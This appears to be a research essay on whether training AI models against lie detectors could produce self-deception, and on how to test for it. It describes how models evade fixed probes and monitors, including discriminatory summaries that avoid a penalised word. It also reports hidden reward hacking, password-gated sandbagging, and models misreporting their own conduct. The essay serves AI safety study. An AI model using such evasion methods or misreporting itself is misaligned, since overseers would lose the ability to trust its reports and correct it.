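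Unlike natural selection, AI training has developers who can reserve a detector for audits, replace it with one that reads something different, or make the misleading behaviour itself less rewarding. Cundy and Gleave found that the results of training with a lie detector depended on how accurate the detector was, how much the model could explore during training, and how strongly training kept it close to an honest starting model, all of which developers control.

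These choices cost money, however. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers can save money by keeping false alarms rare, since each one sends a truthful reply to an expensive reviewer. But a detector set to raise fewer false alarms also catches fewer lies. Cundy and Gleave expect developers to adopt methods like theirs to save money, even though such methods leave the incentive to lie in place.

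The analogy also breaks down if the detector doesn't change during training. In McNally and Jackson's model, cooperators got better at spotting deception as it spread. A developer's detector might stay the same through thousands of updates, so any way the AI finds to evade it would keep working. This would help concealment as much as self-deception.

Overall, this difference makes self-deception less likely when developers use their freedom. If they instead build one detector, train against it and leave it unchanged, it is probably easier to fool than the people human liars had to deceive.

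### Genes and weights

Genes can at most make a person more inclined to form flattering beliefs. They don't contain particular beliefs, such as "I am a generous friend", so each person has to form these from their own experience, sometimes against strong evidence. Natural selection can favour the inclination only if it increases reproductive success on average across many lives and many beliefs.

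Training directly changes the weights, which hold both a model's general tendencies and much of what it represents about itself. It could therefore strengthen the single claim "I test my code thoroughly" without making the assistant more self-deceived about other things. The assistant also wouldn't have to overcome contrary evidence each time, because most assistants don't remember their past work. It could start with each new user holding the same flattering view of itself, with no record of the tests that missed bugs. In this respect, a specific false view of oneself should be easier to produce in a model than in a person.

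The detector can also affect a model in a way that has no counterpart in evolution. A listener who disbelieves a liar may reduce his chances of having children, but her disbelief provides no information about which of his brain cells gave him away. When a model is trained by backpropagating through the detector, the gradients provide similar information about which internal activations gave the model away. This favours concealment over self-deception, at least while shifting the signs of dishonesty is enough to fool the detector.

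Subtracting the reading from the reward is more like natural selection. A reply gets one overall score, much as an organism leaves some number of offspring, and the score doesn't show which part of the reply or the model was responsible. The analogy fits this method best, but there is also the least evidence about how this method would change internal representations.

Some alignment researchers hope that, because training is gradual, it can produce a sophisticated deceiver only by way of an unsophisticated one. A detector that catches the unsophisticated deceiver could then steer training away before the sophisticated one appears. This is reasonable for deliberate lying, which presumably starts out clumsy, but less convincing for self-deception. An assistant that separately learned a flattering description of itself and a habit of writing weak tests would never have gone through a stage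 of clumsy lying for the detector to catch.

Developers can also change something other than the weights. One proposal from an online discussion is to use the reward to revise a model's prompt, written in plain language that the model has to follow. Developers would read the finished prompt to see what the model had learned, and would edit it or start again if they disliked the result. Any readiness to mislead users would then have to appear in the prompt as an instruction, or at least in some form that people could read. The participant who suggested this doubted that the prompt would stay readable for sufficiently capable models. Evolution had no comparable option, since nobody could read the changes it made to our ancestors' genes.

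Another difference is that natural selection never stops, whereas developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* argues that a capable AI could keep searching after release by trying different ways of thinking until one works. People do this too when they learn which excuses others accept. But unless a model has memory, or its developers train later versions on its conversations, what it discovers in one conversation won't affect the next.

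### A mind that is already divided

Evolution didn't have to build self-deception from nothing, because most of what happens in the brain already happens outside awareness. In Discover's *Lying to Yourself Helps You Lie to Others*, Trivers says our senses give us a detailed and accurate view of reality, but this view is often distorted by the time it reaches our conscious minds. On this view, the accurate information is already in the brain, and evolution only had to bias what reaches consciousness.

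It is an open question whether language models have a similar division. It might lie between the small reportable part that Gurnee and colleagues found in a model's internal states and the rest of those states, or between choosing an answer and explaining it, where Hopkins and colleagues suspected a gap. Yuan and colleagues' results are consistent with such a gap, since the written reasoning behind deceptive recommendations held no readable trace of what led to them. A second model that read most of the reasoning could predict an honest recommendation about 97% of the time, but did little better than guessing when the recommendation was deceptive.

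In Trivers's account, a self-deceiving person holds the truth unconsciously, whereas a model may never have connected its description of itself with its behaviour.

Blandfort (2026) found evidence of such a gap in *Strangers to Themselves*. The study measured how often models did things like giving in to pushback, misusing a tool or lying under pressure, and asked each model to predict its own rates. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with behaviour, which rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. But the correlation was 0.28 when models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behaviour at least as well as its own predictions did. Models also understated harmful behaviour when they described themselves instead of a generic agent.

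So these models seem to describe how AI assistants generally behave, with a bias in their own favour, and to have little special knowledge of themselves. A person has to lose or avoid self-knowledge to become self-deceived in the way Trivers describes, but a model may have very little self-knowledge to begin with. A model is therefore more likely than a person to sincerely describe itself falsely, although this is only an error, not self-deception, until training rewards it.

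Inaccurate self-knowledge could be hard to correct. Blandfort fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, which improved some narrow predictions. But the training also changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict, and the improvement didn't carry over broadly to other behaviour. If teaching accurate self-knowledge is this difficult, it may be harder to train an assistant to be honest when honesty requires knowing that the tests it wrote are weak. Training it to write better tests could be easier.

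Other evidence suggests that capable models are less ignorant of their own conduct. Hopkins and colleagues showed models transcripts of their own replies and asked whether they had lied. Small models did little better than guessing, but the largest, Qwen3-235B, scored between 0.98 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. This doesn't necessarily contradict Blandfort's result, because a model with the transcript in front of it could judge its reply as an outsider would. Models generally did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they had. A model may recognise a lie in a transcript without knowing what it would do next time or why.

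The division in people also lets a self-deceiver keep the truth and recover it later, as in Jian and colleagues' account of temporary forgetting. No evidence so far shows that networks already have a way to store truths that their self-model excludes. The lack of a link between behaviour and self-description makes the simple kind of self-deception more likely in models, but there is less reason to expect the kind in which the truth can be recovered.

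### Who pays for a false belief

An animal that misjudges itself suffers the harm itself. Any resulting injury or death counts in natural selection, however long after the false belief it happens. Even so, Lamba and Nityananda warn that some of the harm from human overconfidence can fall on others, because banks and armies that promote overconfident people may take more risks.

When an AI system deceives itself, nearly all of the harm can fall on others. Suppose the coding assistant's weak tests miss a bug that brings down a customer's website six months later. The assistant's training ended long before, so its reward is the same as if the code had worked. Training penalizes a false self-model only if it tests for the resulting harm.

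The earlier calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. With a penalty weight of 1, self-deception beat concealed deception as long as the extra harm to planning lowered its score by less than 0.06. If the full harm over the life of a project were 0.5 and training scored whole projects, self-deception would lose badly to both concealment and honesty. But unlike an animal, which bears the consequences of all its mistakes, a model might be scored only on tasks where a tenth of the harm appeared. Its score would then fall by 0.05, and self-deception would still come out ahead.

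With longer training tasks, the score should reflect more of the harm that self-deception causes. If an assistant had to maintain its own code for weeks, its bugs would lower its score, and it would score higher with an accurate estimate of how reliable its tests were. Developers could also add tasks that reward accurate predictions of the model's own performance. In both kinds of task, a self-deceived model would face some of the disadvantages that self-deceived people face in ordinary life.

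Cooney and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal in many contexts, since otherwise it couldn't follow a coherent strategy without getting caught. A self-deceived model could still mislead people through a fixed habit, but it would struggle to coordinate a long plan that its self-model didn't include. A model's freedom from the consequences of its false beliefs therefore raises the chance of self-deception more for short tasks and simple habits than for long schemes.

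### What the argument needs from the analogy

The argument from human evolution applies to AI training only if the detector misses what drives the behaviour and training still rewards misleading people. A system that misleads people while believing what it says then scores better than one the detector catches lying.

Self-deception in an AI doesn't require the system to feel fear, have a conscious mind or want to think well of itself. Hopkins and colleagues mention the stick insect, which makes other animals believe it is a twig without planning to deceive them. Evans and colleagues also leave human psychology out of their definition of AI lies. Self-deception requires more than either of these, because the system must represent itself in some way and do so inaccurately, but it doesn't have to represent itself as a person would.

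Once the argument leaves out human psychology, the human evidence also supports less of it. The experiments with paid persuaders show that people who gain from convincing others become overconfident. They don't show how often gradient descent would produce a false self-model, because people already have a divided mind, a wish to look good and a limited ability to lie. At most, the human case shows that selection against signs of lying can favour sincerely held false beliefs in one kind of mind.

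Even when the two conditions make self-deception advantageous, another strategy may be more advantageous or easier for training to reach. Concealing a knowing lie can meet the same conditions whenever the detector misses such lies, and models seem to face fewer of the burdens that make lying hard for people. The analogy is therefore most useful for a case that human evolution probably never produced, in which a detector catches nearly every knowing lie and only sincere falsehoods remain advantageous.

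## How a self-deceived system could be told from an honest one

To tell a self-deceived coding assistant from an honest one, researchers have to compare the assistant's self-model with what it does, or with the computation that produces its behavior. Testing whether it believes what it says isn't enough, because both kinds of assistant would pass. Researchers could ask the assistant to predict its own behavior and check the prediction, change the factor it gives as its reason and see whether its behavior changes, or use a detector that never influenced its training.

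### Asking for a prediction

Suppose researchers give the assistant 200 programming tasks, let it write tests for its own code, and then plant one bug in each program. The share of bugs the tests catch measures how thorough they are without relying on what the assistant says. The researchers also ask the assistant what share its tests would catch. If it predicts 90% and the tests catch 35%, its self-report is 55 points too high.

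Blandfort ran a test of this kind on twelve models and nine behavioural evaluations, and the results show that a model can easily fail for reasons other than self-deception. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, separately for each academic subject, and compared these rates with the model's predictions. The study also estimated how well a perfect predictor could have done given the noise in the measurements, because a low score might otherwise mean only that there was nothing stable to predict.

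The average behaviour of the other models predicted a given model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.53, more than double the correlation for the model's own predictions. When asked directly, models understated their harmful behaviour by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 42 points on the worst evaluation. Large errors in the flattering direction are therefore normal, so the assistant's 55-point error would be weak evidence of self-deception. Blandfort suggests that while a model processes a single prompt, it may not represent how often it does something across many situations. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a model for keeping track of this.

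It would be more informative to see how the error changes during training, and on which subjects. Suppose the assistant's error about its tests grows from 20 points to 55, while its error about something that never affected its reward, such as how often it writes comments in its code, grows from 10 to 15. The difference is

(55 − 20) − (15 − 10) = 30 points

This would suggest that training made the assistant's account worse where accuracy put it at a disadvantage. But it wouldn't show that the account was sincere, because an assistant hiding its weak tests would make the same false prediction. Researchers could reward accurate predictions to give the assistant a reason to tell the truth, but Blandfort tried changing models' incentives and couldn't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

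The prediction must also be about the same circumstances as the behaviour. Asad and colleagues showed models two of their own replies to one item, one of which a monitor had flagged as deceptive. They asked the models which reply they would produce, without saying who had written them. The models mostly said they would not produce the flagged reply, and one never put its chance of doing so above 8%. But the flagged replies came from prompts designed to produce deception, so a model that imagined an ordinary prompt could have been right, and its answer would not then be evidence of a false self-model.

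### Changing the reason the assistant gives

If the assistant says it chooses its tests by thinking about which mistakes are likely, researchers can check this by finding the internal pattern that represents the risk of a bug, strengthening it, and seeing whether the assistant writes more demanding tests. They can then do the same with the pattern for a rival explanation, such as how likely the tests are to pass. If the tests change only in the second case, the assistant has given the wrong reason.

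A simpler version changes the prompt instead of the internal states. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) compares how likely a model is to give each answer with and without a hint, which shows whether the hint influenced it. It then trains a probe to recognise that influence from a single run. Researchers could similarly give the assistant the same task with and without a notice that someone will plant bugs in its code. Mirtaheri and Belkin used a similar comparison to label their cases of rationalisation.

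A model can also fail this test through ordinary ignorance, as Claude 3.5 Haiku would with its false account of how it does addition. Even an honest model can fail for technical reasons. According to *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted without regularisation, a penalty that keeps their weights small, tend to pick out patterns that are easy to read but don't change behaviour when researchers edit them. The researchers might strengthen such a pattern, see no change in the tests, and wrongly conclude that the assistant had misreported its reason. Regularised probes did better, finding patterns that closely matched those from a method that selects patterns by the effect of editing them.

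A model may also have two causes for the same behaviour, so that removing one makes no visible difference. A large enough edit can change behaviour just by disrupting the model. Researchers should therefore compare each edit with a random one of the same size and test each edit at several strengths.

### Keeping a detector out of training

A detector stays independent of training only if developers don't use it to compute rewards, filter data, or choose between versions of the model. Developers already withhold some signals from training for this reason. If the assistant learned to evade the detector used in training, a different kind of detector might still detect its lies. The second detector is less useful if researchers built it from the same examples as the first, because the same lies may then evade both.

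A held-out detector of lying can help separate concealed deception from self-deception, but it can't separate self-deception from honesty. To do that, it has to read something closer to the computation that drives the assistant's behavior. One option is a probe for whether the assistant represents a given test as able to fail. Researchers can label the training examples by running the tests on broken code, without deciding what the assistant believes. If the probe shows that the assistant represents most of its tests as unable to fail, that conflicts with a self-model in which it is thorough.

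Such a probe can raise false alarms because training changes internal states even when nobody trains against the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that can teach a model to bluff. It fitted a probe to the original model to distinguish problems with derivable answers from those without, then applied it unchanged after training. In ten training runs that collapsed, the probe still ranked the two kinds of problem well, scoring between 0.92 and 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5. But its readings had shifted so that even the underivable problems averaged between +2 and +13, although a positive reading was supposed to mean that the answer could be derived. The derivable problems averaged between +22 and +27.

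Someone using the original cutoff might have concluded that the model now believed nearly every problem was solvable. That would look like a sincere false belief, even though the model still represented solvable and unsolvable problems differently. Researchers therefore need to reset the cutoff with new labelled examples before drawing conclusions about belief.

The table gives the results to expect if the tests work and the assistant goes on saying that it tests thoroughly.

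| Assistant | Prediction of its own conduct | Changing its stated reason | Held-out lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Accurate | Changes the tests | Quiet |
| Mistaken | Inaccurate | Makes little difference | Quiet |
| Self-deceived | Inaccurate, mostly where accuracy would cost reward | Makes little difference | Quiet |
| Concealing | Inaccurate unless it has a reason to be accurate | Makes little difference | Fires |

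The mistaken and self-deceived assistants differ mainly in what keeps the error in place, so researchers can tell them apart by correcting both self-models, resuming the original training and seeing whether the error returns. Correcting a self-model is difficult in practice. When Blandfort retrained models on their own records, the models' behaviour changed too, so their new self-descriptions were partly out of date.

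### Why deception detectors are hard to validate

All of this depends on working detectors, and there is no good way yet to show that a detector works. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda attribute the shortage of confidently labelled examples to three problems.

It is often unclear whether a behaviour is strategic. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be trying to mislead its owner or may have learned that whining opens the door. We could learn more by seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. A similar doubt applies to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The model earned reward for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries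 more critically. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think that, in such a narrow task, this is more likely to be a reflex than a plan to fool the monitor.

This resembles the coding assistant's situation, although the monitor read the model's text, not its internal states. If it was a reflex, the model could have kept discriminating without being aware of why it wrote as it did. The example shows how reward and monitoring together could favour behaviour that leaves no deceptive thought to detect, but it doesn't show that the model had a false view of its own reasons.

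Another problem is that a model may say something false as part of a role-play, without trying to make anyone believe it. One prompt from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and voice, as though it were writing fiction. When asked directly, the larger models that the researchers tested judged most prompts of this kind unrealistic.

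Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it usually kept that identity even after a user told it to stop role-playing. When they instead told it to pretend to be Qwen, it dropped the identity easily. One sentence in a prompt may therefore have led Gemini to make a sincere but false claim that it was Qwen. A researcher who compared that claim with what Gemini says elsewhere would have labelled it a lie.

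These problems arise because it is hard to establish what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. We know roughly what animals want, so we can infer something about their beliefs from their actions, but we are uncertain about both what language models want and what they believe. A chatbot also does little except talk, so when it makes two conflicting statements, there may be no action to show which one it believes. The researchers are more hopeful about agents, such as coding models, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements.

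Self-deception makes the labelling harder, because researchers often treat consistent answers to rephrased questions as a sign of belief. They would label the self-deceived assistant's claims honest, and a detector would then score better by not flagging them. The assistant's actions wouldn't show what it believes either, since no single belief about its thoroughness predicts both what it says and the tests it writes.

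The workarounds also lose much of their value. Some researchers take their labels from a model's chain of thought, but a self-deceived assistant wouldn't write down an intention to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda propose games in which players benefit from lying. A working lie detector should help its user win, so researchers could test it without labelling individual lies. But even a perfect lie detector would give no advantage against a self-deceived player.

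Planting a known false belief is more promising. Researchers could train an assistant to write weak tests, then fine-tune it on documents that describe it as a careful tester. They could then see whether the prediction and editing tests detected the false self-model. They would have to check that the assistant had accepted the description, because this kind of fine-tuning sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. The false self-model would also be a planted error rather than self-deception, because reward wouldn't have kept it in place.

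### Asking a more honest version of the model

Another approach is to make a model more honest and then ask it about itself. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried this at Anthropic with Claude models in five settings:

- The model gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to want the answers for a harmful purpose.
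- The model does badly at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password.
- The model follows an encrypted instruction and denies doing so.
- The model has learned to exploit the biases of the reward models used in training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this.
- The model plays a role that puts it under pressure to lie, using prompts from MASK.

The researchers used no labelled examples from these settings, because developers wouldn't have labels for the questions that matter most, such as what a model's goals are. Their best method was to fine-tune the model on honest replies to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when they added a prompt that encouraged honesty.

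The researchers also tested whether models could recognise their own lies. They quoted a conversation back to the model that had produced it and asked whether it contained false statements. The models scored 0.82 on average, and the best version with honesty training scored 0.88. Probes and direct changes to internal states did worse. Even models that had learned to lie could often identify their lies in a separate conversation. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that consistent deception doesn't easily arise by default. But nobody had trained these models to defend their lies across different situations.

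These methods only bring out what a model already knows. Wang and colleagues define lying as only those false statements that someone could in principle detect with access to the model and no outside knowledge. That excludes sincere mistakes, so the self-deceived assistant has no lie to confess. Making it more honest would not change its false answer, and developers might trust that answer more.

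The model with the hidden interest in reward-model biases shows the difficulty. Wang and colleagues made the least progress with it. Honesty training raised its honesty rate to 36%, compared with 10% with prompting alone. Some of its confessions were detailed and correct, so it knew something about its habits. But the researchers couldn't be sure it knew its goals the way it knew ordinary facts, so they didn't know the highest honesty rate it could reach. The remaining denials could be lies, or the model might not have known any better.

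Honesty training could still help if the assistant has accurate knowledge of its tests but a false view of itself. Wang and colleagues' definition doesn't require the model to be thinking of the truth when it speaks. Researchers could quote one of the assistant's tests and ask whether that test would fail if the function returned zero. If the assistant correctly answers no for many tests and then describes itself as thorough, it has contradicted itself. This works only if the false belief hasn't spread to its judgement of individual tests.

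### A direct experiment

The experiments so far study separate parts of the argument. To test whether detector pressure causes self-deception, researchers could train several copies of one model on the same coding tasks, with reward for work that looks tested. The copies would differ only in how a lie detector affected their training:

- No detector influences the reward.
- The detector's reading lowers the reward.
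- Training backpropagates through the detector.
- The researchers shuffle the detector's readings among the replies before lowering the reward, so the penalties are the same size but unrelated to lying.

The shuffled version is needed because any penalty could disturb a model's view of itself. Each version would need many runs, since a single run could give an unusual result by chance. In a second set of runs, researchers could plant bugs during training and reward only the tests that catch them. If self-deception depends on a reward for misleading people, it should be rare in that set.

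After training, the researchers would measure how many planted bugs the tests catch, whether the assistant's claims are sincere, and how accurate its self-model is. Sincerity is the hardest to measure, because a held-out detector may miss a lie. In a final round, the researchers could reward the assistant mainly for code that works, and let it give up a small part of that reward for an outside review of its tests. Its choice could provide better evidence of sincerity than the detector does. An assistant that secretly knows its tests are weak should choose the review, while one that sincerely believes it is thorough should decline and lose reward as a result.

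The self-deception argument would gain strong support if assistants trained with a detector kept producing weak tests, passed the held-out sincerity checks, declined the review, and had less accurate self-models than assistants in the other runs. Their self-models wouldn't have to become less accurate during training. If the error started at 40 points and fell to 15 without a detector but stayed at 40 with one, detector pressure would have kept the assistant from learning the truth about itself. The case would be stronger still if the error came back after being corrected.

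Other results would count against self-deception. If training with the detector mostly produced better tests or honest admissions, the pressure would have worked as developers intended. If the assistants kept writing weak tests but paid for reviews, they would be concealing what they knew. If their self-models were equally inaccurate with and without the detector, the likely cause would be ordinary ignorance.

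The detector might also have little effect of any kind. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* reports surprisingly little optimisation against probes in FAR.AI's reinforcement learning experiments. The team suggests that entirely new representations are hard for models to learn late in training, and that suppressing existing ones makes models less capable.

### The closest study so far

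*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) comes closest to this experiment. It trained Qwen3 14B by backpropagating through probes for dishonesty, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The probes were updated after each change to the model so that they could follow its representations. On 100 MASK prompts, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several, and the model stayed about as capable. Probes trained from scratch on the finished models still detected dishonesty with scores of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the original model.

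In a parallel experiment on harmful requests, the researchers left some probes unchanged, and the models learned to satisfy those probes completely while still helping with the requests. With updated probes, harmful replies became much less common, but the models rarely refused outright. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, answered as though "bomb" meant an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. It is unclear whether the model actually misread the request. If it did, training against a probe changed how the model understood the request, which is at least similar to the kind of change that self-deception would need.

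The results are encouraging about honesty, and they weaken the claim that training through a detector must destroy the signs that later audits rely on. But the researchers used the probes as the only training signal for honesty, so the model was not rewarded for misleading people. MASK also counts an answer as honest if it matches what the model says without pressure, so a self-deceived model would pass. The new probes were trained on examples of models following instructions to deceive, so they could show that this kind of lying was still detectable, but not that the model's view of itself was accurate.

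Researchers could turn the study into a direct test by adding a reward for work that only looks good and asking the models to predict their own behavior before and after training. A negative result would still leave some doubt, because a 14-billion-parameter model may have too limited a self-model for training to distort.
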